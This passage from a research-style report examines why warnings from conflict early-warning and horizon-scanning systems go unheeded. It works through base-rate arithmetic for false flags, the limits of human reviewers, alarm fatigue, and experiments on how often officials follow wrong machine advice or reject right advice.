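Officials can also trust the index too much. Bressan reports that analysts see its numbers as a "largely objective basis" for arguing for prevention. However, the developers deliberately preferred false alarms to understating the risk. This is defensible in a warning system, but an official who reads the scores as neutral measurements will overestimate the danger.

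Analysts' judgements get less scrutiny than statistical models. Researchers can score a model against what happened, but analysts rarely have to state their judgements in a form that anyone could score. Bressan fears that the more persuasive person may then prevail over the better evidence, and recommends that analysts give their estimates as percentages so that others can check them later. Without such estimates, a director who prefers the expert to the index cannot know which has been right more often.

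*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of policymakers at a March 2025 workshop in Brussels with researchers, EU officials and the German Foreign Office. Most of the policymakers regularly used quantitative data, but few had taken up AI tools. They complained of poor access and too little training, and had doubts about data quality. Panellists added that many desk officers lack the skills to interpret data. The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on forecasting, so their colleagues may well use such tools even less.

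The panel also reported that analysts with deep regional knowledge "refine" predictions before policymakers see them. This might mean correcting the model's mistakes or adjusting an unwelcome forecast until it agrees with what the analyst already believed. An office could find out which by keeping the original and refined predictions and scoring both for accuracy a year or two later.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

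SWP's study gives an example from 1931 of good advice that was not followed. Germany and Austria were planning a customs union, which France and Czechoslovakia opposed. Gerhard Köpke, a department head in the German Foreign Office, foresaw the trouble and suggested inviting both countries to join as equal partners. His superiors did not act on the suggestion, for reasons SWP could not determine, and the project collapsed that September.

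Ninety years later, SWP had a German company's language model generate five short scenarios from a summary of one diplomatic instruction. In one, Germany excluded Austria from the union, which made no sense. The researchers were more interested in another, which hinted at bringing in Czechoslovakia, but Köpke had already put that idea in writing. The ministry had too few people willing to act on it in 1931, so getting the idea again from a language model might not have helped.

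Later cases follow the same pattern. According to *Früherkennung und zivile Krisenprävention*, a German article from about 2014, analyses had pointed to dangerous ethnic tensions before the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, but apparently nobody gave them enough credence or political weight. Bressan adds that the EU increased its spending on crisis prevention in Georgia only after the 2008 war, despite specific outside warnings beforehand. The EU also made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the 2012 crisis or in Burkina Faso before 2015.

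Researchers picked these examples because disaster followed, and they rarely write about warnings that officials ignored without consequence, so the examples don't show that officials ignore most good warnings. They also don't show that officials distrust computers in particular, because nothing in these accounts links the warnings to forecasting software.

Officials do sometimes respond to warnings. When opposition politicians asked about the locust swarms in East Africa, the German government replied that it had known of the emerging plague in autumn 2019 and had responded with monitoring and funding. The largest grant it listed for the UN's food agency, €21 million, ran from January 2020. The government did not say whether PREVIEW had contributed to the warning.

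Competing priorities explain part of the gap. According to Bressan, the EU and its members spend most of the money they label as prevention on managing acute crises, and attention goes to whatever is in the news. A war that has started will nearly always take priority over one that might start in two years. Officials also get little credit for prevention, because if the violence never comes, people doubt that it was ever likely.

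Some officials also distrust probabilities. Schvitz and colleagues report resistance to algorithmic decision-making, and some decision-makers put more trust in intelligence collected by people. Others treat probabilities too crudely, such as the analysts Bressan mentions who care only whether a probability reaches 51%, or "more likely than not". A ministry following that rule would do nothing about a 30% chance of civil war, although that is ample reason to update an evacuation plan.

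Some of this distrust is reasonable. A forecast of rising violence may not show who is fighting, where they are or how many people are in danger, and panellists at the Brussels workshop stressed that policymakers also need this information. A desk officer may set such a forecast aside simply because they don't know what to do with it.

It is also unclear who has to follow up on a warning. EU delegations must report on what they have done about it, but they usually get no extra money and have no binding duty to carry out the recommendations. Bressan found in 2021 that Germany's coordination group had no substantial power over foreign policy, and that the use of new analyses too often depended on individual officials' enthusiasm. Diplomats also change posts regularly, which makes responsibility even less clear.

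### Would closer links to decisions help?

Many people in the field conclude that early warning now needs better links to decisions more than better forecasts. *Crisis radar* (2024), from the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, found that German institutions often make too little use of the results from their crisis-prediction tools. It describes improving connections between ministries and levels of government as the major task. Bressan likewise considers weak preventive action the EU system's greatest shortcoming.

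Bressan's remedy comes from humanitarian aid. Before the rainy season, an aid agency agrees on a threshold, a plan and a budget. If forecast rainfall passes the threshold, the agency releases the money automatically, so nobody has to argue for it as the flood approaches. Bressan argues that foreign ministries could adapt this approach to conflict, with longer lead times.

Automatic funding is harder to use for conflict, however. The German government considers it most suitable where there are measurable indicators and thresholds, such as the amount of rain, and there is no such measure for an approaching coup. Because nobody reviews a warning before it triggers automatic funding, any check has to take place earlier, when officials choose the threshold. A false flood alarm may waste some supplies, but a ministry that visibly prepares for a coup nobody is planning could offend a friendly government.

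The forecasts may not yet be good enough to justify a closer link to decisions, because they work best where violence is already under way. A budget that closely followed the EU's index would favour countries such as Yemen, where prevention comes too late, over quiet places where it might be cheap and effective. In Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic, the parliamentary office found poor data and inadequate modelling as well as problems with the link between warnings and decisions. A suspected case could take up to 72 hours to pass through the reporting system.

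A ministry could instead require a written reply to each warning and let officials decide what action to take. When a country crossed the threshold, a named official would have to state within, say, two weeks whether the warning was credible and what the ministry would do about it. This would take little work and would make one person responsible for the follow-up. After a few years, the ministry could also use the replies to count how often officials had rejected a warning because they thought it was wrong, and how often they had believed it but had no money to act.

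## Why are most flags about rare events false, and what can a reviewer change?

When software searches for something rare, even a good system usually raises more false flags than true ones, because there are far more unimportant items to misjudge. A ministry that counted officials' replies to these flags would probably find that they had rejected most of them, and many of those rejections could be right.

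Three rates determine how many flags are real. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all scanned items that are real signals. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real signals that the system flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of all other items that it flags by mistake. If the system scans N items, b × N of them are real, and it flags d × b × N of those. It also flags f × (1 − b) × N of the rest. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

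PPV = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a unit scans 10,000 items, of which 20 matter. The system flags 90% of those 20 and 2% of the other 9,980. The reviewer receives 18 true flags and about 200 false ones, so about 8% of the flags are true.

Better detection would barely help, because catching all 20 signals would raise the PPV only to 9%. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most such detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100 two decades later, and only rare exceptions reached one in 1,000. In the example, 15% of the flags would be real at the first rate and 64% at the second.

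An 8% chance that a flag is correct is still about 40 times the base rate. The reviewer should doubt each flag, but has far more reason to read a flagged article than one picked at random.

Similarly, five out of six people identified by the EU's automated screening of air passengers are false matches, according to a European Commission figure. The EU's highest court repeated the figure, and the digital-rights group EDRi quotes it in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that EU law requires a person to review every match individually.

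### Accuracy figures and impressive coincidences

The system in the example classifies 98% of items correctly, yet 92% of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, because it would miss only the 20 signals. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also notes that a model can be 99% accurate without detecting any rare events.

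Test results can mislead too. Suppose a supplier tests the same system on 100 real signals and 100 irrelevant articles. The system raises 90 true flags and two false ones, so the supplier can truthfully report that 98% of the flags were right. In the unit's own work, where real signals are much rarer, the figure would be 8%. An official who hears such a claim needs to ask how common real signals were in the test.

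A flag can also look convincing because it is based on many matching indicators. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but the system flags anyone who matches any 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it would raise about 226 false alerts.

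Adding data can make false alerts much more common. In Pollanen's model, doubling the number of attributes to 2,000 without raising the threshold would produce more than 80,000 false alerts. If a coup warning shows 15 red indicators, the reviewer should therefore find out how many indicators the model tracks and how many are usually red in a country where no coup occurs.

### What reviewers gain and lose

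A reviewer raises the share of real signals by passing a larger share of the true flags than of the false ones. Suppose a careful reviewer passes 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. That lets through about 14 true flags and 20 false ones, so about 42% of the passed flags are real. A reviewer who rubber-stamps flags might pass 95% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, and only about 12% of the passed flags would be real.

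A reviewer can't raise the PPV just by rejecting more flags. One who rejected every other flag without reading it would lose nine real signals and leave the PPV at 8%. The careful reviewer raises it by being eight times as likely to pass a true flag as a false one, compared with only about 1.6 times for the rubber-stamper.

If an equally careful colleague then independently reviews everything the first reviewer passed, about 85% of the flags that both pass are real, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 real signals are left. The reviewers rejected six or seven of the missing signals, and the system never flagged the other two.

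The unit could instead pass a flag if either reviewer accepts it. This would keep about 17 of the 20 signals but let through 38 false flags.

| Review | Real signals passed, out of 20 | False flags passed | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| One rubber-stamping reviewer | 17 | 120 | 12% |
| One careful reviewer | 14 | 20 | 42% |
| Two careful reviewers, both must accept | 11 or 12 | 2 | 85% |
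| Two careful reviewers, either can accept | 17 | 38 | 31% |

The right choice depends on what happens to a flag that passes. Finding five or six more real signals may justify 38 false flags if an analyst then spends another morning on each flag, but probably not if each one goes to a minister.

The 85% also depends on the two reviewers judging independently. If the second reads the first reviewer's note and repeats its reasoning every time, the share stays at 42%. If the second does this for half the items and judges the rest afresh, the share rises only to 54%.

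People can make the same mistakes even when they have no earlier note to copy. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. They missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%), especially if it was hard to see. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random. Weak signals are more like the hard-to-see targets. But in these experiments the same person looked twice, and a colleague with different knowledge might notice more.

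Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can even increase the share of rare cases missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. Voting corrects errors only if most people are right, and here most people tended to make the same mistake.

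### People miss rare targets

The students missed so many cancerous cells partly because the cells were rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 observers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

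Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the normal workload. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result.

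The effect can be stronger for the rarest targets. Players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them from other objects, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which suggests publication bias inflated the average. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

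In the worked example, a reviewer who became stricter might pass only 50% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The share of true flags among those passed would rise from 42% to 47%. An office that tracked only this share would record an improvement, even though the reviewer would now be rejecting nine true flags instead of about four.

How far this applies to horizon scanning is uncertain, partly because the reviewer checks only the items the system flags, not all 10,000. Real signals make up 8% of flagged items, compared with 0.2% of all items, but 8% is still low enough for the effect to appear in experiments.

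Hasty answers also explain part of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. An analyst who spends half an hour on a report is less likely to make this mistake, but lapses of attention could still matter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to such lapses, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public.

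Feedback may matter most. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, because the feedback reminded them that targets were rare. Horizon scanners may wait years to learn whether they were right. Without feedback, people sorting ambiguous items can even shift the other way and widen the category. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals spot fake identity cards, describes an experiment in which blue dots became rare and people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, an analyst in a quiet year might start to treat ordinary protests as signs of a crisis.

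So reviewers of weak signals could become either too strict or too lenient, and these experiments, which mostly used pictures, don't show which is more likely. An office could find out by checking how its reviewers' decisions change as real signals become rarer, for instance by planting test items.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The reviewer in the example receives about 11 false flags for every true one. Checking all 218 flags at half an hour each would take nearly three working weeks. People who review this many false flags every month may start to ignore the system, which is known as false-alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect.

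Experiments support this, but the effect is not always large. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. The experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

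False alarms can have serious consequences outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false tornado warnings raises expected deaths by 12% to 29%. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patients' monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off.

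*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that aircraft were getting too close, from five air traffic control facilities. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

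One plausible reason is that controllers could watch the aircraft on radar themselves, so they did not need the alert to know whether there was a danger. An analyst who has followed a country for ten years can also judge a flag from their own knowledge. A new desk officer who knows the country mainly through the system's flags is more likely to judge the next one by whether recent flags were right.

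Stating the probability that a flag is real may also help. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, more people took a precaution when forecasts gave probabilities than when they made flat recommendations, which lost credibility after false alarms. An official told that a flag has an 8% chance of being real has little reason to feel misled if it turns out to be false.

Designers often accept many false alarms to avoid missing anything. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Military software for detecting underwater mines takes the same approach, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021).

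Past a certain point, making the system more sensitive can reduce the number of real signals that get through review. Suppose the unit in the example lowers its threshold, so that the system flags 95% of real signals and 5% of everything else. It finds one more signal and raises about 300 more false flags. If the extra work then leads the careful reviewer to pass only 70% of true flags instead of 80%, about 13 real signals get through instead of 14. The tornado study similarly concluded that America's weather service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

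Missing a disaster also damages trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failures to warn of the eruptions at Ontake, Japan, in 2014 and Whakaari, New Zealand, in 2019 drew lasting criticism. A ministry that set its threshold only to avoid false alarms would risk missing a disaster and losing trust in the same way.

### Detection rates for events without precedent

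The worked example assumes that somebody knows the detection rate is 90%. To calculate that rate, the unit would need a list of all 20 real signals, including the two that the system did not flag.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, shows how much such misses can matter. When the AI found 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, brought 25 to the target. Even when the AI found every error it was able to detect, flagged-only review brought 21 jurisdictions to the target and the combination brought 27, because the AI still could not detect some kinds of error. A horizon-scanning system could likewise be excellent at detecting coups that follow army mutinies but unable to predict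 any other kind.

Having few past events to test on adds to the uncertainty. A system that caught 18 of 20 known signals could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. If only three comparable events have ever happened, catching all three is weak evidence, since a system with a detection rate of 37% would do so one time in 20. If developers also used those events to build the model, catching them is even weaker evidence. For an event that has never happened, the unit can only test the system on events it judges to be similar.

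The base rate is just as uncertain. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 2% of flags would be real if five items in 10,000 mattered, and about 31% if 100 did. For a new kind of threat, a scanning unit may have no good way to tell which base rate is closer to the truth.

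## How often do officials follow wrong machine advice or reject right advice?

The number of mistakes an office makes depends on the base rate and on how often its reviewers accept false flags and reject true ones. No published experiment appears to have counted both errors among horizon scanners, intelligence analysts or diplomats at work. The closest experiments tested members of the public, American military cadets, American national security professionals and Dutch civil servants on short tasks that researchers had prepared.

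### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment is about aircraft. In a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only city residents.

Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the plane was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively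 tested or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

Across all these conditions, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on participants' AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn scored from 0 to 1 by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score change their answer 20% of the time. The rate rises to 25% as scores increase, then falls to 16% at the highest score. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this interpretation, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge can tell when to check it.

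But the curve includes every change of answer after AI advice, even changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would have given 2.5.

The top end of the curve is doubtful too. With *x* as the AI background score, the model has the form

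log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of changing divided by the chance of not changing, and the constant stands for everything else in the model. The curve peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The figure of 16% belongs to a score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background at all. The survey therefore supports a rise and a fall, but it doesn't show that people who know a lot about AI follow it less than beginners do.

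The average score was 0.23, well below the peak of the fitted curve, though the raw rates peaked nearer the average. A one-day AI course might therefore lead a ministry's staff to follow machine advice more often without making them any better at telling when it is wrong. However, the survey compared different people and did not test the same people before and after a course.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the AI was right only about half the time, regardless of how thoroughly its makers had supposedly tested it. Participants gained nothing on average by following it, but they couldn't have known that. An official who trusts a scanning system because the supplier calls it "extensively tested" is in much the same position.

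### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were also young and had attended university. They thought future officers might defer to machines because combat leaves little time to think, or might be careful because of their training.

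Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to identify it. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. By the published count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

A regression in the same paper estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, roughly double the first figures. The difference seems to come from the denominators. The first figure for the public, 9%, is 143 errors in 1,592 trials, but 1,592 is about the number of easier trials in which this group received any AI advice, right or wrong. The regression used only trials with wrong advice. If about half of the advice was wrong, there were about 796 such trials, and 143 errors is 18% of those. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge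 of and attitudes to AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the count | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

To judge its reviewers, an office needs to know what share of wrong advice they accept, because the share of all items on which they are misled also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Reviewers who accept 18% of wrong advice will be misled on about 2% of all items if a tenth of the advice is wrong, and on about 16% if nine-tenths is. The scanning system in the earlier example sent its reviewer about 200 false flags. The reviewer would accept about 17 of them at the cadets' rate and about 36 at the public's. These numbers only give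 a sense of scale, since recognising a wing in ten seconds has little in common with assessing a report of a planned coup.

Even the higher rates may be too low, because the regression appears to include trials in which the person was already wrong before receiving wrong advice. For example, if a cadet had already mistaken an enemy plane for a friendly one and the AI identified it the same way, the advice could not have led the cadet to give up a right answer.

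The figures for rejecting right advice have a bigger problem, because they probably include many trials in which a cadet gave the right answer, received the same answer from the AI, and kept it. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials contained right advice, they were counted as rejecting it in 229 of roughly 258, or 89%. Yet these cadets had identified 77% of planes correctly in practice, though the main rounds were harder. Keeping a right answer that the AI confirmed is not algorithm aversion. The 44% and 45% are therefore not clean measures of how often people reject right advice that contradicts them, and they can't support the paper's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups.

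Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show why someone keeps an answer after the AI contradicts it. The person may distrust the AI or simply feel sure of the answer.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training made the cadets more careful, but say their experiment can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25. But in the regression, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one from 2022. A score of 0.41 would put the cadets almost at the peak of that curve, where people change their answers most, although the two papers calculate the score slightly differently.

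The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The regression adjusts for this, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Cadets earned a small course credit for taking part, and fewer than half of the 529 invited finished the survey, so those who did may have been keener than the rest. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

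Cadets seemed to show good judgement in relying more on an adviser described as well tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds with that adviser and in 4.6% with one described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). In this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but in an agency it should be related. Responding to such labels will make officers better calibrated if the labels are accurate, but it will also make them easier to mislead with inaccurate ones.

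The experiment could not measure omission errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. The participants were also cadets in their early twenties, and officers or analysts with 20 years' experience may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing them next.

### Professionals who took little advice from anyone

The fourth experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 experienced US national security professionals with 301 members of the public recruited online. The professionals were mostly government employees and contractors, and their average age was 46.

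All participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American country, the EU or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. They then received advice and could revise their answers. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but both groups received the same numbers.

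The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An official who starts at 60%, receives advice of 20% and settles on 50% has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. In earlier research, people typically moved 30% to 35% of the way, although they would usually have been more accurate if they had moved halfway. The professionals gave advice less weight than that, whether it came from people or an algorithm. Members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. Their final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from the algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

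Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring good advice, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they took little advice. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which measures error from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on cyber sanctions, which it gave a 12% chance and which came on 29 December 2016. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. A forecast of 12% isn't necessarily bad just because the event happened, but with only three events, luck can easily decide which group looks more accurate.

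They treated human advice in much the same way, so their behaviour doesn't look like a special distrust of machines either. Another experiment in the same paper, with members of the public, shows that faith in oneself can easily be mistaken for distrust of algorithms. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A ministry that wants its regional experts to use a conflict model more might therefore gain little by explaining how the model works, since some of them would ignore a colleague's forecast too.

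People's stated trust in machines may be a poor guide to how they behave. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they liked a combination of human and algorithmic advice best. These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them, which depended on how far it was from their first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

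If officials behave the same way, a survey of their trust in AI won't predict what they do with a particular flag. A system that states its forecasts too confidently may also persuade officials who call themselves sceptics.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in 2023 on how people in the Netherlands use advice in public-sector decisions. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, but this does not show that they resisted bad advice.

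The second experiment replicated this result and also tested selective adherence, following advice only when it fits one's stereotypes. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment is the most relevant because its participants were 1,345 civil servants. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might have faded since, and officials elsewhere might never have experienced it.

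In a foreign ministry, the stereotypes would more often concern countries. Suppose a system flags signs of an army mutiny in two countries, with equally strong evidence for each. A desk officer believes the flag about the country with three recent coups and dismisses the one about a stable ally. Some of this is reasonable, because past coups do raise the risk of another. It becomes selective adherence when the officer gives the country's reputation more weight than its record justifies, or counts the past coups again when the model has already included them.

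An overall error rate would hide this. If an officer sees 50 false flags about the coup-prone country and 50 about the ally, and accepts 20 of the first group and none of the second, the overall rate is 20%, not much higher than the public's in the aircraft experiment. But all the errors concern one country, and the same officer may be rejecting every true flag about the other. A ministry could test for this pattern by giving different officers the same flag with the country's name changed, at least when the other details don't reveal the country.

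### What studies of language models add

Most of these experiments used advice that amounted to a single word or number. Language models produce paragraphs, and people can argue with them.

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people help with forecasting questions. They designed one group's assistant to give good advice and another's to be overconfident and tend to ignore base rates. A comparison group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. The assistants improved forecasting accuracy, but average accuracy doesn't measure how often people accepted a bad forecast.

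*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that separated right answers from wrong ones. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Participants relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources or when their explanations contradicted themselves. So people don't accept text just because it is fluent. But a false account of a troop movement may contain no contradictions for an official to notice.

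Cybersecurity teams do work closer to horizon scanning, such as sorting reports of possible threats. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study of people making security decisions with and without a language model. The model could improve their accuracy, but it could also make them rely on it too much and think less independently.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models also make over-reliance harder to count, because their output is complex and conversational. In the aircraft experiment, each recommendation was either right or wrong. A two-page summary of embassy reporting might contain 30 accurate statements, a wrong date and a false claim, and leave out the most important cable. An analyst who corrects the date but misses the false claim has checked the summary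 and still relied on it too much.

The same paper also counts reported failures. Its researchers had three language models label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The count can show whether reports of over-reliance are becoming more common, but it can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how often people relied on AI without a problem or how many errors went unnoticed.

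None of these works measures how often intelligence analysts or diplomats accept a false statement from a language model. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, points out in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts must constantly evaluate both how a piece of intelligence came about and whether it is accurate. Researchers would need to test at least these two judgments, because an analyst might notice that a claim has no source and still believe it, or accept a false claim because the source looks respectable.

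### Can people trust machines both too much and too little?

Some of these studies seem to show that people trust machines too much, and others that they trust them too little. The findings conflict partly because researchers chose to give different advice. For example, an official who can't tell right advice from wrong might follow 30% of all machine advice. In an experiment that offers only right advice, this official would reject 70% of it, which looks like algorithm aversion. In an experiment that offers only wrong advice, the same official would follow 30% of it, which looks like automation bias. The official behaves the same way in both experiments, and the underlying problem is the inability to tell right advice from wrong.

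Daschner and Obermaier observe in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that forecasting researchers have put growing effort into getting people to use algorithmic advice and have largely ignored the risk that the advice is bad. The aircraft experiments are valuable because they mixed right and wrong advice, although the published count of rejections is hard to interpret.

Studies also differ in whether they compare machine advice with no advice or with human advice. In Skitka's flight simulations, students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert and found little difference, and the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). These results are compatible, because people may follow a wrong machine about as readily as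 a wrong colleague and, with either, may make mistakes they would have avoided alone. If that is true of officials, a ministry would not solve the problem by replacing its software with an equally good human adviser.

The way researchers ask the question also matters. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, discuss conflicting results from earlier experiments. In some, people preferred algorithms until they received feedback on how the forecasts had turned out, and then preferred human judgement. In experiments on extending a series of past figures, the pattern was the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the method was responsible, because some researchers had asked people to choose between two sources and others had measured how far people moved towards advice. Officials do both, and a finding about one may not apply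 to the other. An EU director deciding between the conflict index and a regional expert is choosing a source, while an analyst who adjusts a draft after seeing a model's forecast is taking advice.

#### Task, expertise and stakes

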